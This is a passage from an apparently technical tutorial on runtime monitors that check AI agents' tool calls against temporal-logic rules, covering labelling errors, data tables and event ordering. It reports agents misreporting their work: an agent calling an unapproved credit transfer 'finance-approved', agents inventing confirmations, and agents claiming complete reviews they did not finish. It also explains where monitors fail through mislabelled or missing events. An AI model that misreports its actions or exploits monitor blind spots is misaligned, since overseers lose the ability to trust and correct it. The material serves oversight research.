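At event 3, no test passes or fails, so the "since" bit keeps its value of 1 from event 2. The failure at event 4 sets it to 0. Event 5 contains no failure, but only a new pass could set the bit back to 1, so it stays 0. The merge at event 6 therefore breaks the rule.

Havelund and Roşu's basic program stores two bits for each subformula, one for the current event and one for the previous, which makes 12 here. But Rule 1 needs only the previous value of the "since" bit, so one bit is enough. In general, the monitor needs one bit per temporal operator, and the time per event grows in proportion to the length of the formula. A formula with ten "since" operators needs ten bits, while an automaton with a state for every combination of those bits would have 1,024 states.

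Evaluating the propositions usually takes more work than computing the recurrence, so Havelund and Roşu arrange the generated code to evaluate a proposition only when the result depends on it. This matters more for agents, whose labeller may be a language model that takes seconds and costs money. In Rule 1, the monitor needs the value of "failed" only when the previous "since" bit was 1 and the tests haven't just passed. If they have just passed, the new bit is 1 whether or not "failed" is true, and if they haven't and the previous bit was 0, the new bit is 0.

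After a violation, Bauer and colleagues' automaton stays in its "violated" state forever, because no later event can make the trace satisfy the rule. The recurrence keeps checking, so it can report a second bad merge separately and allow a merge after the tests have passed again. This is usually more useful for a deployment that runs for months.

The recurrence needs a starting value, and the "since" bit starts at 0. If the monitor starts, or restarts after a crash, when a version has already passed its tests, it blocks the merge until the tests pass again. For Rule 1, this is safer than wrongly allowing a merge. But under a rule that forbids merging while a critical report is open, a starting value of 0 would make the monitor miss a report that was already open and allow the merge. The operator should therefore save the bits along with the log.

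### Tables for rules with data

To apply Rule 1 to every version, the monitor needs one "since" bit per version. It can equally store the set of versions whose bit is 1, here called the clean set:

new clean set = versions that just passed, plus those in the old clean set that did not just fail

Suppose versions 7 and 8 pass, and version 7 then fails. The clean set goes from {7} to {7, 8} and then to {8}. At that point, merging version 8 follows the rule but merging version 7 breaks it.

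MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, works with tables of this kind. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain that it evaluates the negation of the rule, so that each row in the final table describes a violation. For Rule 1, the negated condition is:

merge(v) and not (not failed(v) since passed(v))

MonPoly evaluates the formula from the innermost subformula outward. It computes the set of clean versions, then removes them from the table of versions merged at the current event. If version 7 remains, MonPoly outputs that version number, which is more helpful than reporting only that the rule was violated.

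If a rule has a time limit, the tables also contain timestamps. If Rule 1 accepted only passes from the last seven days, each row would need the time of the pass, and MonPoly would delete rows older than a week. For Rule 2, MonPoly keeps each critical report in a table until the log has moved past the report's deadline. MonPoly accepts future operators only if they have a time limit, so it rejects "eventually acknowledged" without a deadline.

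MonPoly can also count and add, as Rule 3 requires. Basin and colleagues illustrate this with a bank rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. In their log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two withdrawals 40 days apart, which the rule allows. Identical rows in a table count only once, so the rule includes each event's position in the log to keep equal withdrawals by the same user separate. In Rule 3 the machine's identifier normally keeps the rows distinct, but a machine that stopped and started again within the hour would count only once.

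### Why the tables must stay finite

MonPoly only accepts formulas whose intermediate results each fit into a finite table. The result of "failed(v)" fits because only finitely many versions have failed at any event. But "not failed(v)" on its own doesn't fit, because it holds for infinitely many possible version numbers, including numbers that no version will ever have.

A formula is safe-range if its form guarantees a finite set of results. Roughly, a negated part may only remove rows that another part has already supplied. "Merge(v) and not failed(v)" is safe-range because the merges supply a finite list, and "not failed(v) since passed(v)" is safe-range because the passes do. Rule 1 in its original form is not safe-range, because "merge(v) → …" also holds for every version that nobody is merging. This is one reason to monitor the rule's negation instead.

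A variable in the wrong place can also break the condition. Suppose Rule 2 should record which agent a acknowledged a report, and someone writes "for every report r and agent a: critical(r) → eventually within 60 minutes acknowledged(a, r)". Its violations are all pairs of a critical report and an agent that did not acknowledge it in time, and nothing limits the possible agents. The formula also wrongly requires every agent to acknowledge every critical report. The intended rule says "eventually within 60 minutes, there is an agent a such that acknowledged(a, r)". Its violations don't include an agent, so the table of violations is finite. Basin and colleagues describe the same mistake in a rule about managers approving reports.

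They call formulas that pass this test "monitorable", a different property from the one defined earlier in terms of final verdicts. MonPoly first tries to rewrite an unsuitable formula, and its check option shows which subformula is at fault. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) describes a more general approach from database theory, which translates any query into two safe ones. If the second holds, the original query has infinitely many answers. Otherwise, the first gives the same answers as the original.

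### Decision diagrams and verified monitors

DejaVu, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus describe in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, avoids the restriction on negation by representing sets of values as binary decision diagrams. It gives each new value a binary code in order of appearance. Each diagram is a graph that tests the bits of a code one after another and ends in 1 if the value belongs to the set and in 0 if it doesn't.

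Suppose the codes have two bits, and versions 7, 8 and 9 have received 00, 01 and 10. The code 11 is reserved for all versions that have not appeared yet. The codes for the set {7, 9} are the ones that end in 0, so its diagram only tests the last bit. To negate the set, DejaVu swaps the diagram's accept and reject results. The new diagram accepts 01 and 11, which stand for version 8 and every version still to come. An infinite set therefore takes no more space than a finite one. The rest of the method is the past-time recurrence, with a diagram replacing each of the recurrence's bits.

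DejaVu handles Rule 1, but its logic can only refer to past events and, in its basic form, has no time limits, so it can't express the deadline in Rule 2 or the one-hour window in Rule 3. It can test whether two values are equal, but it has no efficient way to test whether one is smaller. A rule that the Committer may never merge a version older than the last one it merged would therefore need MonPoly.

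Havelund and colleagues tested MonPoly and DejaVu on a rule that allowed a user to access a file only while logged in and while the file was open. On a trace of 1.1 million events, MonPoly took over 16 hours and DejaVu took 37 seconds. The traces began with a long series of logins and file openings, so both tools had to store a lot of data. With a rule about the order of items in a queue, MonPoly was slightly faster on about 5,000 events, and DejaVu stopped with an error on about 10,000. These measurements are old, and tools related to MonPoly now have a faster way to evaluate the "since" operator.

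A first-order monitor is a complicated program, and a bug in it could hide violations. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and extracted a running program, VeriMon, from the proof. They compared its output with that of other monitors and found discrepancies. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* extended the verified monitor with the counts and sums that Rule 3 needs. Basin, Krstić and colleagues report in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* that the verified monitors are somewhat slower than the optimised ones, but can also be used just to test the faster tools.

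*Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022) added definitions that refer to themselves, which could express chains of delegation. An agent acts for a user if the user delegated work to it directly, or if an agent already acting for the user passed the work to it. A rule could then restrict every agent in a chain of any length.

Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu on 483 recorded attacks in which agents made a series of tool calls, using rules simple enough for all three. All three flagged the same 347. For such rules, the choice of tool doesn't affect the verdict, and running two of them is an easy way to check for bugs.

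### What each construction costs

| Construction | Rules it can check | What it stores between events | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-verdict automaton | LTL that looks forward, without data | one state; the table of moves can be doubly exponential in the formula's length | The rule is short and fixed, and the verdict should come as early as possible. |
| Progression | LTL, without data | a formula, at worst exponential in the original length | Rules change during operation, or people want to read what is outstanding. |
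| Past-time recurrence | "always" with a past-time condition, without data | one bit per temporal operator | The decision depends only on the past, as with permission to merge. |
| MonPoly or VeriMon | data, deadlines and counts, in safe-range form | tables that can grow with the trace | The rule has a deadline or a count, such as Rules 2 and 3. |
| DejaVu | past-time rules with data and unrestricted negation | decision diagrams that can grow with the trace | The rule resembles Rule 1, and the log is long. |

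Memory has a fixed limit without data, but *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* points out that with data it can grow for as long as the system runs. The clean set for Rule 1 contains every version that has passed and not failed since, even if no one has used it for years. If 1,000 new versions pass their tests each day and none later fails, the set has 365,000 entries after a year.

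Whoever writes the rule can prevent this growth by setting a time limit on passes, so that the monitor can delete old ones. They can also record when work on a version ends and change the condition to "(not failed(v) and not closed(v)) since passed(v)". Closing a version then removes it from the set. If somebody tries to merge it later, the monitor blocks the merge until the tests pass again, so the new condition can't let an untested version through.

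### One monitor for a hundred agents

Suppose each of 100 agents must read the contribution guide and then receive a task before it may write to the codebase. For one agent, this rule has four states: the agent has done neither, it has read the guide, it has received a task after reading the guide, or it has written too early.

A single automaton for the whole group would need a state for every combination of the individual machines' states, which makes 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60. No computer could store its table of moves. The monitor can instead run 100 separate instances of the four-state machine. They can all use the same four-row table, and each stores only its current state, which takes two bits. Storing all 100 current states takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

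The per-agent instances lose no information, because 200 bits are exactly enough to distinguish 4^100 combinations. The large automaton is wasteful because it lists every combination in advance, although a run passes through only a few of them. Each event belongs to one agent, so the monitor updates only that agent's instance. The group has violated the rule as soon as one instance reports a violation. Each additional agent adds two bits to the instances' total storage but would make the large automaton four times as big.

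Several monitoring tools do this automatically, creating one automaton for each combination of data values that appears in the trace. Havelund and colleagues describe this method, called trace slicing, as very efficient but limited in the rules it can express. Splitting the log also lets several computers share the work. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked logs with over 26 billion events by splitting them into slices and running MonPoly on each slice. The same approach would work for Rule 1, with one slice per version.

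This saving depends on each instance needing only its own agent's events. Rules that connect agents reduce it, by an amount that depends on the connection. For example, a rule against mutual favours might forbid an agent from approving another agent's work if that agent has approved its work on the same day. The monitor then has to store facts about pairs of agents. With 100 agents there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and a similar rule about three agents would involve 970,200 ordered triples. Both numbers are far below 4^100, but they grow faster than the number of agents.

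Rule 3 covers all the agents together but takes little memory to monitor, because it doesn't matter which agent started a machine. If every machine starts only once, a monitor written for this rule can store just the last 50 start times. When another machine starts, the monitor checks the oldest of the 50. If that start was less than an hour ago, the new machine is the 51st within the hour. The memory needed doesn't grow with the number of agents. But slicing the log by agent would not work, because one monitor has to receive every start.

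Some rules that connect agents also depend on the order of events on different agents. Suppose no agent may deploy code while another agent is changing the database. One shared counter of unfinished database changes would be enough if the monitor receives the events in the right order. If the TestRunner finishes a change just before the Committer deploys, the rule holds, but if the monitor receives the two events in reverse order, it reports a false violation. A hundred separate instances for the contribution-guide rule would not have this problem, because each needs only the order of events on its own agent.

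## Turning text and tool calls into events

A monitor computes its verdict from the propositions that hold at each event. A labeller has to determine which ones hold from tool arguments, error codes and prose. If the labeller marks a failed test run as passed, the monitor will allow the merge even though it applies its rule correctly.

The correctness proofs do not cover this step. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a policy checker for tool-using agents and proves, in the proof assistant Lean, that the checker returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula. The theorem holds for every formula, every history and every interpretation of the basic propositions, so it would still hold if the labeller marked every message as an approval. Alamdari and colleagues explicitly assume a perfect labeller, which never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one, in their theorem that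 their monitor's final verdicts are sound. Missing events are as harmful as wrong labels. *SoK* notes that a monitor can be sound over its trace while "the trace omits the failure".

### What can be read and what must be judged

Some propositions need no interpretation. *AgentLTL* records each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the trace, so a program can check whether an agent called "search" with a particular argument. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) does the same for three agents that give weather reports, greetings and farewells. Its six propositions mark calls to three tools and transfers of control to three agents, and the monitor does not use the text the agents write. One rule requires a transfer to the greeting agent to lead to a call of the greeting tool and then a transfer back. Ten runs of a short conversation broke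 no rule when a strong model filled all three roles, but some runs broke rules when a small model filled two of them, and the monitor flagged those runs.

For the code-review deployment, the sources would look like this:

| Proposition | Where it comes from | How to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| merge of version v | the Committer's tool call | read the tool name and the version argument |
| v passed, v failed | the test tool's result | read the outcome field and the version |
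| machine m started | the result of the call that starts it | read the machine's identifier |
| report r is critical | the Security agent's message | judge the text, unless the message has a severity field |
| r acknowledged | the Orchestrator's message | judge the text, unless the reply carries the report's number |

Only Rule 2 needs judgement here, which may be typical of well-structured work. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks agents' plans and actions in Lean. In its workflows, code or external tools could check 1,302 of 1,460 predicates. The other 158 needed a language model, for example to decide whether a run contained enough evidence that a bug fix was comprehensive.

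A monitor can read a field exactly and still miss an event if it is the wrong field. If the Committer has a general tool for running shell commands, it can merge a version without ever calling the merge tool, and the command may be inside a script. A record from the code repository would be a better source for "merge". "Passed" should become true when the result arrives, because a call only shows that somebody started the tests. But a monitor meant to stop a bad merge has to treat the proposed call as the merge.

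Some predicates require judgement because they depend on what a message means, such as whether it approves a change, promises a follow-up or discloses a password. A search for the word "approved" also matches "not approved yet". *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines the choice between code and a language-model judge for each predicate. Code that checks a fuzzy predicate will silently miss violations on every agent that uses the check. Using a judge for a simple predicate, such as comparing two dates, wastes a model call. When language models made this choice, those that missed the fewest violations also incurred the highest costs. A rule works only if every predicate is assigned correctly, so errors compound. If each choice is independent and has a 95% chance of being right, a rule with ten predicates has about a 60% chance of being handled correctly. For a handful of important rules, a person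 should make the choice.

### An agent's claim of approval

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, insists that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In a test from *Instrumental Choices* (2026), for example, a Gemini Flash agent transferred cloud credits and falsely described the transfer as "finance-approved" in its final answer. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and reported a confirmation dialog that the tool output did not contain. The agent then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never received.

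False reports of finished work are common enough to matter for Rule 1. In the review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misleadingly either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that it was incomplete. Only the test tool's own result should therefore set "passed", not a message from the TestRunner that all tests passed.

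The message is still good evidence that the TestRunner made the claim. A separate proposition can record that, and a rule can compare the two:

always, for every version v: claimed_pass(v) → (not failed(v) since passed(v))

This catches a false report before anybody acts on it. A labeller may have to recognise the claim, but a labelling mistake can't allow a merge, because Rule 1 doesn't use the claim.

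*AgentLTL* has a similar check for final answers that doesn't use a judge. A program extracts the identifiers, file paths and numbers from the answer and checks that each appeared in some tool output. This catches invented file names but misses false sentences made of real names, so an agent could still write that a test passed when the log shows it failed.

### When the monitor receives too little

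A trace usually contains more than a monitor needs, and there are good reasons to cut it down, such as privacy and speed. Ferrando gives an exact condition for how much can go. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives when the full trace is τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the question it has to decide. The observation is sufficient if, for all traces τ and τ′ that the deployment can produce:

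if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)

In other words, traces that produce the same observation must have the same correct answer. If this condition holds, an exact monitor exists at least in principle, because each observation can be mapped to the answer shared by all the traces that produce it. If the condition fails, no exact monitor exists in any logic, because some traces with the same observation need different answers and the monitor can give only one.

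Rule 1 fails the condition as soon as somebody drops the version number from the events:

| Full trace | What the monitor receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 passes; merge of version 7 | passed; merge | allowed |
| Version 7 passes; merge of version 8 | passed; merge | violated |

The monitor could block both merges to be safe, but then it would block every merge that follows the rule. The events could safely omit the number only if the deployment kept a separate log and monitor for each version, because then the second trace could not occur.

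Ferrando demonstrated the failure with a scripted workflow in which an agent may send a report about an incident only after approval for that same incident. Six of the eight requests to send a report were unsafe. With the full observations, the monitors blocked all six and allowed the other two. Without the incident identifiers, one unsafe report went out because an approval for incident A also counted as approval for a report about incident B. When the approval monitor received the reporting calls but not the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. The requests were chosen to expose these failures, so the numbers don't estimate how often the failures would happen in practice.

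Filtering can also change what a formula means. Another of Ferrando's rules allows a repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps, where each event counts as one step. Suppose an approval is followed by seven diagnostic readings and then a repair. The approval is eight steps old, so the repair breaks the rule. If an engineer filters out the diagnostic readings to save time, the approval is one step old and the monitor allows the repair. A window measured in minutes would give the same result with or without the filter, as long as the remaining events keep their timestamps.

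"Next" and "previously" depend on the filter in the same way. In the weather example, time advances only when an agent calls a tool. The rule that the greeting must come next therefore allows a chat message between the transfer and the greeting, as its author intended. In such cases the filter is part of the rule, so anyone who changes one has to check the other.

### Language models as labellers and as judges

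When a proposition needs judgement, a language model can either label single events and leave the temporal reasoning to a monitor, or read the whole log and judge compliance itself. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches. They call the first one TRAC, which combines a labeller with the progression described in the previous section. The labeller may take earlier steps into account, and TRAC saves every step at which the remaining formula changed, so users can see which events led to a violation.

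They tested it in three simulated environments:

- In Trucks, a logistics puzzle from a planning competition, an agent delivers 20 packages with one truck. The 27 rules include "package 2 should be delivered before package 1".
- In TextWorld, a text game, the agent cooks a meal under four rules. One says that it may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps.
- In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the agent measures temperatures under five rules. It must, for example, measure a substance before putting it into a box.

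The logs came from several language-model agents that sometimes broke the rules in their prompts. Alamdari and colleagues gave the same logs to four kinds of auditor: a judge with the rules in English, a second judge that also had examples of compliance and violation, a third that also received the propositions that were true at each step, and TRAC with a language model as labeller. They scored each auditor by F1, averaged over 40 runs. F1 combines the share of an auditor's detections that were right with the share of real cases it detected.

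TRAC scored highest in all three environments, even with a small labeller. Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was keeping track of how the steps fitted together rather than recognising what had happened at each step.

The scoring favours TRAC somewhat. The correct answers came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by interpreting an English rule differently from its formula. The monitor also restarts a rule after each violation, so a judge that counted repeat violations differently would score worse even if it understood the log.

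The labellers' own accuracy varied more between environments than between models:

| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

The last two columns support Alamdari and colleagues' claim that language models are very effective at labelling, but in Trucks every model got more than one label in five wrong. Larger models did no better there than the smallest, which suggests that the task lacked something a stronger model couldn't supply. One possible reason is that many Trucks propositions depend on what earlier actions did, not on the wording of the current one. Ordinary code could track such facts exactly, including whether a storage area is free.

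A second experiment isolated the judges' temporal reasoning. Each step of an artificial trace was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The attributes were random, so a judge could not guess what came next from world knowledge, and labelling was trivial. The judges had to decide whether a complete trace satisfied a rule, and half of the traces did. The simple rule was "A happens, and later B happens", and the complex rule was a tree of such sequences with 16 branches.

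- *Distance.* The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell to nearly chance level, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, frontier models declined too.
- *Number of rules.* Accuracy fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Smaller models already declined noticeably with simple rules, and frontier models did so with complex ones.
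- *Number of propositions.* Each step described more and more objects, most of them irrelevant. Again the smaller models declined on the simple rule, and the frontier models only on the complex one.

The result for the number of complex rules is harder to interpret than the others because the distances also changed. The average gap was about 23 steps with one rule and 117 with five, so distance may explain some of the drop in accuracy. Neither more precise English nor adding the LTL formula reliably raised accuracy. The judges had no tools, and a judge that could write and run a program might do much better, but that program would be a temporal monitor.

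### Predicting a violation and stepping in

Alamdari and colleagues also used the monitor to steer agents. Before each step, the system samples several possible continuations of up to three steps from the agent's model and runs the monitor on each. If the share that contains a violation exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It samples five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
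- It adds the formula that remains after progression to the prompt, in English, and tells the agent to double-check its answer.
- It takes the next action from a second copy of the model, whose prompt contains only the rules and not the task.

Over 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and the agents' task scores did not fall significantly. How well each intervention worked depended on the model and the environment, so an operator would have to test them on the intended deployment.

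The sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment, so the forecast can't predict events that depend on it. In the code-review example, sampling could reveal that the Committer is about to merge an untested version, but not that a test now running will fail. Sampling also requires several extra model calls per step, and lower violation rates don't guarantee that the next action obeys the rule.

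### How labelling errors add up

A labeller that is right 99% of the time sounds reliable. Suppose it checks every event for the rule "no agent ever discloses a password", and on each harmless event it has a 1% chance of reporting a disclosure. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 200 events is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The monitor raises a false alarm in about 87% of such runs. Lowering this to 5% would require the labeller to make no more than one such error in about 3,900 events.

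Real violations are then hard to find among the alarms. A hundred runs of this length contain 20,000 events and produce about 200 false alarms. If they also contain two real disclosures and the labeller labels both correctly, only about 1% of the alarms are real.

Exact propositions make false alarms less likely. In the same calculation, if only 20 of the 200 events are free text and code handles the rest, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 18%.

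With other rules, the damage depends on which proposition is wrong. For Rule 1 and a single version, the past-time monitor behaves as follows:

| Wrong label | Consequence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A pass that never happened | The monitor allows merging an untested or broken version. | until it records a failure |
| A missed failure | The monitor allows merging a broken version. | until it records a later failure |
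| A failure that never happened, or a missed pass | The monitor blocks a good version. | until it records a new pass |
| A merge that never happened | There is a false alarm if the version isn't clean. | one event |
| A missed merge | A forbidden merge may go unnoticed. | one event |

Errors in "passed" and "failed" persist because the monitor stores their effect in its "since" bit. The labeller should therefore prioritise those two propositions and, above all, avoid missing failures. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* treats wrong labels as one of four kinds of noise, along with lost, repeated and reordered events, and examines which rules are immune to each. Rule 1 is immune to immediate repetition, because recording the same event twice in a row leaves the "since" bit unchanged, but it is not immune to the loss of a failure.

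### Working with an imperfect labeller

The easiest remedy is to ask the agents for structured data. If the Security agent has to file reports through a tool with a severity field, the monitor can read "critical" directly from that field. But the agent now judges severity instead of the labeller, and it may enter "low" for a critical flaw by mistake or to avoid the deadline. A labeller could still read the text and flag reports whose wording doesn't match the field.

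Labelling each event several times and taking the majority label reduces random errors. If three labellers each err on 1% of events independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%, and the chance of a false alarm over 200 events drops from 87% to about 6%. This requires three times as many calls. The gain is much smaller when the labellers are copies of the same model, because they will often misread the same sentence in the same way.

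Alamdari and colleagues reset the monitor to the original formula after a final verdict, so one wrong label doesn't leave the rule violated forever and an operator can count how often violations occur. But resetting also erases the monitor's record of earlier events. Suppose a rule forbids all merges after a code freeze. If the Committer merges after a freeze, the monitor reports a violation and resets. It then accepts the next merge because it no longer has a record of the freeze. Ferrando rejects resetting as a general repair because it can erase approvals and revocations that still count. A past-time monitor can report repeated violations without resetting.

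A labeller can also abstain when it is unsure. The monitor then uses a third value, "unknown". If a version was clean and the labeller can't tell whether a message reports a test failure, the "since" bit becomes unknown, and so does the verdict on a merge at that point. The next clear pass sets the bit to 1, and a clear failure sets it to 0. If the bit was already 0 before the unclear message, it stays 0.

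Marking values only as unknown loses information. Suppose a rule requires only that testing of a version has finished, with either a pass or a failure, and the labeller can't tell which of the two a report describes. If "passed" and "failed" are both marked unknown, "passed or failed" is unknown too, although testing has finished. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, keep unknown inputs as symbols in a formula and solve it as more observations arrive. If the user adds the assumption that "every final test report is either a pass or a failure", the monitor can conclude that testing has finished. If an assumption is false, the verdict may be false too. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor so that it may report true or false only when the observations so far give the observer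 enough knowledge to decide.

Abstaining can leave the monitor with an unknown verdict, and somebody has to decide whether that stops the merge. A labeller that abstains often will either block a lot of good work or send it to a person. The labeller also needs a threshold for abstaining. *SoK* suggests conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

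Given the arithmetic above, it is better to calibrate on whole runs than to limit errors per event. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for systems that observe the world through cameras. A proposition counts as true if the current image, represented as a list of numbers, is close enough to a reference image. In each calibration run, the method finds the largest distance from the reference image among the images for which the proposition is actually true, then sets the threshold from these maxima. With 99 runs and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. The probability that the monitor recognises every true instance in a new run is then at least 95%, however many there are.

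The same method could calibrate a labeller for agents' messages, but it limits only missed instances, so a generous threshold may produce many false positives. The guarantee also requires the new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means coming from the same source under the same conditions. A model update could break this assumption, as could an agent learning to phrase disclosures in a way the labeller misses.

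Finally, the monitor can keep the uncertain label but mark the verdict that depends on it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) adds the verdicts "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" for judgements made by a heuristic component. An operator could then block definite violations automatically and have a person review presumed ones. The mark doesn't show how likely an error is. These verdicts also originally meant something else, that a longer trace could still change the result. The two meanings don't conflict in the paper's system, because none of its rules requires a future event, but Rule 2 would need both. While a report is open, an acknowledgement may still arrive, and the label "critical" may also be wrong, but the operator couldn't tell from "presumably violated" which of the two is in doubt.

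## Ordering the events of several agents in one log

Even with correct labels, a monitor can reach the wrong verdict if it reads events in the wrong order. The simplest arrangement for several agents is a central monitor that receives every event and appends it to a single log. Ferrando's AgenticRV works this way. It numbers events in the order they are delivered, regardless of their timestamps, and does not model clock synchronisation. All the monitors described so far can run on such a log unchanged.

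However, events can reach the log out of order. Suppose a longer check of version 7 fails at 14:00:10, and the Committer merges version 7 one second later. If the failure report waits in a queue for two seconds, the merge comes first in the log and the monitor reports no violation. Sorting by timestamp helps only if the clocks agree. If the TestRunner's clock runs two seconds fast, the merge still comes first in the sorted log.

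### Causal order and consistent cuts

Part of the order is certain without any clock, because a message can't arrive before somebody sends it. Lamport built a partial order on this fact in *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, adapt it to AI agents in their system FORGE. One event comes before another in this causal order if a chain of such links connects them:

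- The same agent produced both events, one after the other.
- An agent received a message before it produced the later event.
- A tool call produced a result, or an agent read a result before it produced the later event.

Suppose the TestRunner passes version 7 and tells the Orchestrator, which proposes the merge to the Committer. These messages put the pass before the merge in the causal order. The TestRunner then runs a longer check, which fails, but no message about the failure reaches the Committer before it merges. If no chain of messages leads from the merge to the failing check either, the failure and the merge are unordered. A monitor can compute the causal order if the log links each message's sending to its receipt, or if messages carry vector clocks, as in Bollig's workflows.

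Causal order matters for rules about influence even when every timestamp is exact. If the Security agent reads a password at 14:00 and the Committer sends an email at 14:01, a monitor that uses only timestamps might flag a possible leak. But if no chain of links connects the two events, the password can't have travelled from one agent to the other, unless they share a file or database whose use the log doesn't cover.

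A cut contains each agent's events up to some point. It is consistent if it contains every event that causally precedes any event in it. For example, a cut that contains the merge of version 7 but not the pass that led to it is inconsistent. A consistent cut describes a global state that could have occurred.

There are usually far fewer consistent cuts than possible orders. Take two agents with ten events each and no messages between them. The number of ways to interleave their events is:

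20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A cut specifies only how many events of each agent have occurred. If two agents have ten events each and exchange no messages, there are 11 × 11 = 121 cuts, all of them consistent. A single message from the fifth event of one agent to the sixth event of the other would leave 124,130 possible orders of the events and 96 consistent cuts.

To check a rule about individual global states, such as "no agent deploys code while another is changing the database", the monitor looks for a consistent cut in which a deployment and a database change are both in progress. It doesn't need to know how the system reached that cut. For some conditions, it doesn't need to examine every cut either. *Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection* (2013) uses regular conditions, which are conditions that hold in the intersection and union of any two consistent cuts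 in which they hold. "The Committer is deploying and the TestRunner is changing the database" is regular. The search can therefore start at the beginning and move an agent forward whenever its current state makes the condition false, which takes at most 20 steps here.

To check a rule about the order of events, the monitor may need to know more than the cut. Suppose two TestRunners check the same version, and one reports a pass while the other reports a failure. The cut with both reports is the same whichever came first, but "not failed since passed" is true only if the pass came last. The monitor can store, with each cut, every value that the "since" bit could have there. That makes at most 242 combinations of cut and bit, still far fewer than 184,756 orders. With only one TestRunner, the order of passes and failures is known, so the cut determines the bit.

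This saving doesn't make large groups easy. Ten agents with ten unordered events each have 11^10 consistent cuts, or about 26 billion.

### Possible and definite violations

When the failure and the merge of version 7 are unordered, the record fits two histories:

| Order | Rule 1 |
|---|---|
| pass, merge, failure | holds |
| pass, failure, merge | violated |

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) introduced the usual way to describe such cases. When it is applied to rules, a violation is possible if at least one order that fits the record contains it, and definite if every such order does. The violation here is possible but not definite. It would be definite if the TestRunner's failure report had reached the Committer before the merge, and impossible if the TestRunner had started the failing check only after hearing about the merge.

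To test for a definite violation, the monitor can move from cut to cut, following only the orders that haven't yet broken the rule. If none of them reaches the final cut, the violation is definite.

A violation can be definite even when its exact moment is unknown. Suppose a rule allows at most 50 running machines, and two agents start 30 machines each and stop none. The number of running machines exceeds the limit whatever the order of the starts, but which agent starts the 51st machine depends on that order.

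If the record is complete and correctly labelled, reporting all possible violations catches every real one, but it also raises false alarms. Reporting only definite violations avoids those alarms but misses many real violations, especially when agents exchange few messages. It makes sense to use both for Rule 1. After a possible violation, the operator can rerun the tests on the merged version, which takes little effort. It is reasonable to revert the merge after a definite violation.

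A violation that is possible but not definite is best reported as "inconclusive". This differs from "undecided", a verdict that later events may settle, because more events usually won't show whether the failure preceded the merge, which requires better information about the order.

### Clocks that agree within a bound

Most deployments have some of that information, because computers regularly synchronise their clocks. Under partial synchrony, the clocks differ by less than a known bound ε. If two timestamps are at least ε apart, the event with the earlier timestamp happened first. If they are closer, the order of the events is unknown unless both belong to the same agent or a message links them.

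Suppose the log records the failure at 14:00:10.0 and the merge at 14:00:10.3. With a bound of 0.1 seconds, the failure came first, and the merge definitely violated Rule 1. With a bound of 0.5 seconds, the result is inconclusive.

A modest bound removes most orders. Suppose the two agents with ten events each take turns, with one event every half second. If ε is 0.6 seconds, only neighbouring events can swap places, which leaves 10,946 of the 184,756 orders and 40 of the 121 cuts. If ε is 0.4 seconds, only one order remains. Language-model agents often take seconds per step, so ordinary clock synchronisation should be enough to order most of their events. Events would remain unordered mainly where many agents act at once or an outside vendor's clock is unreliable.

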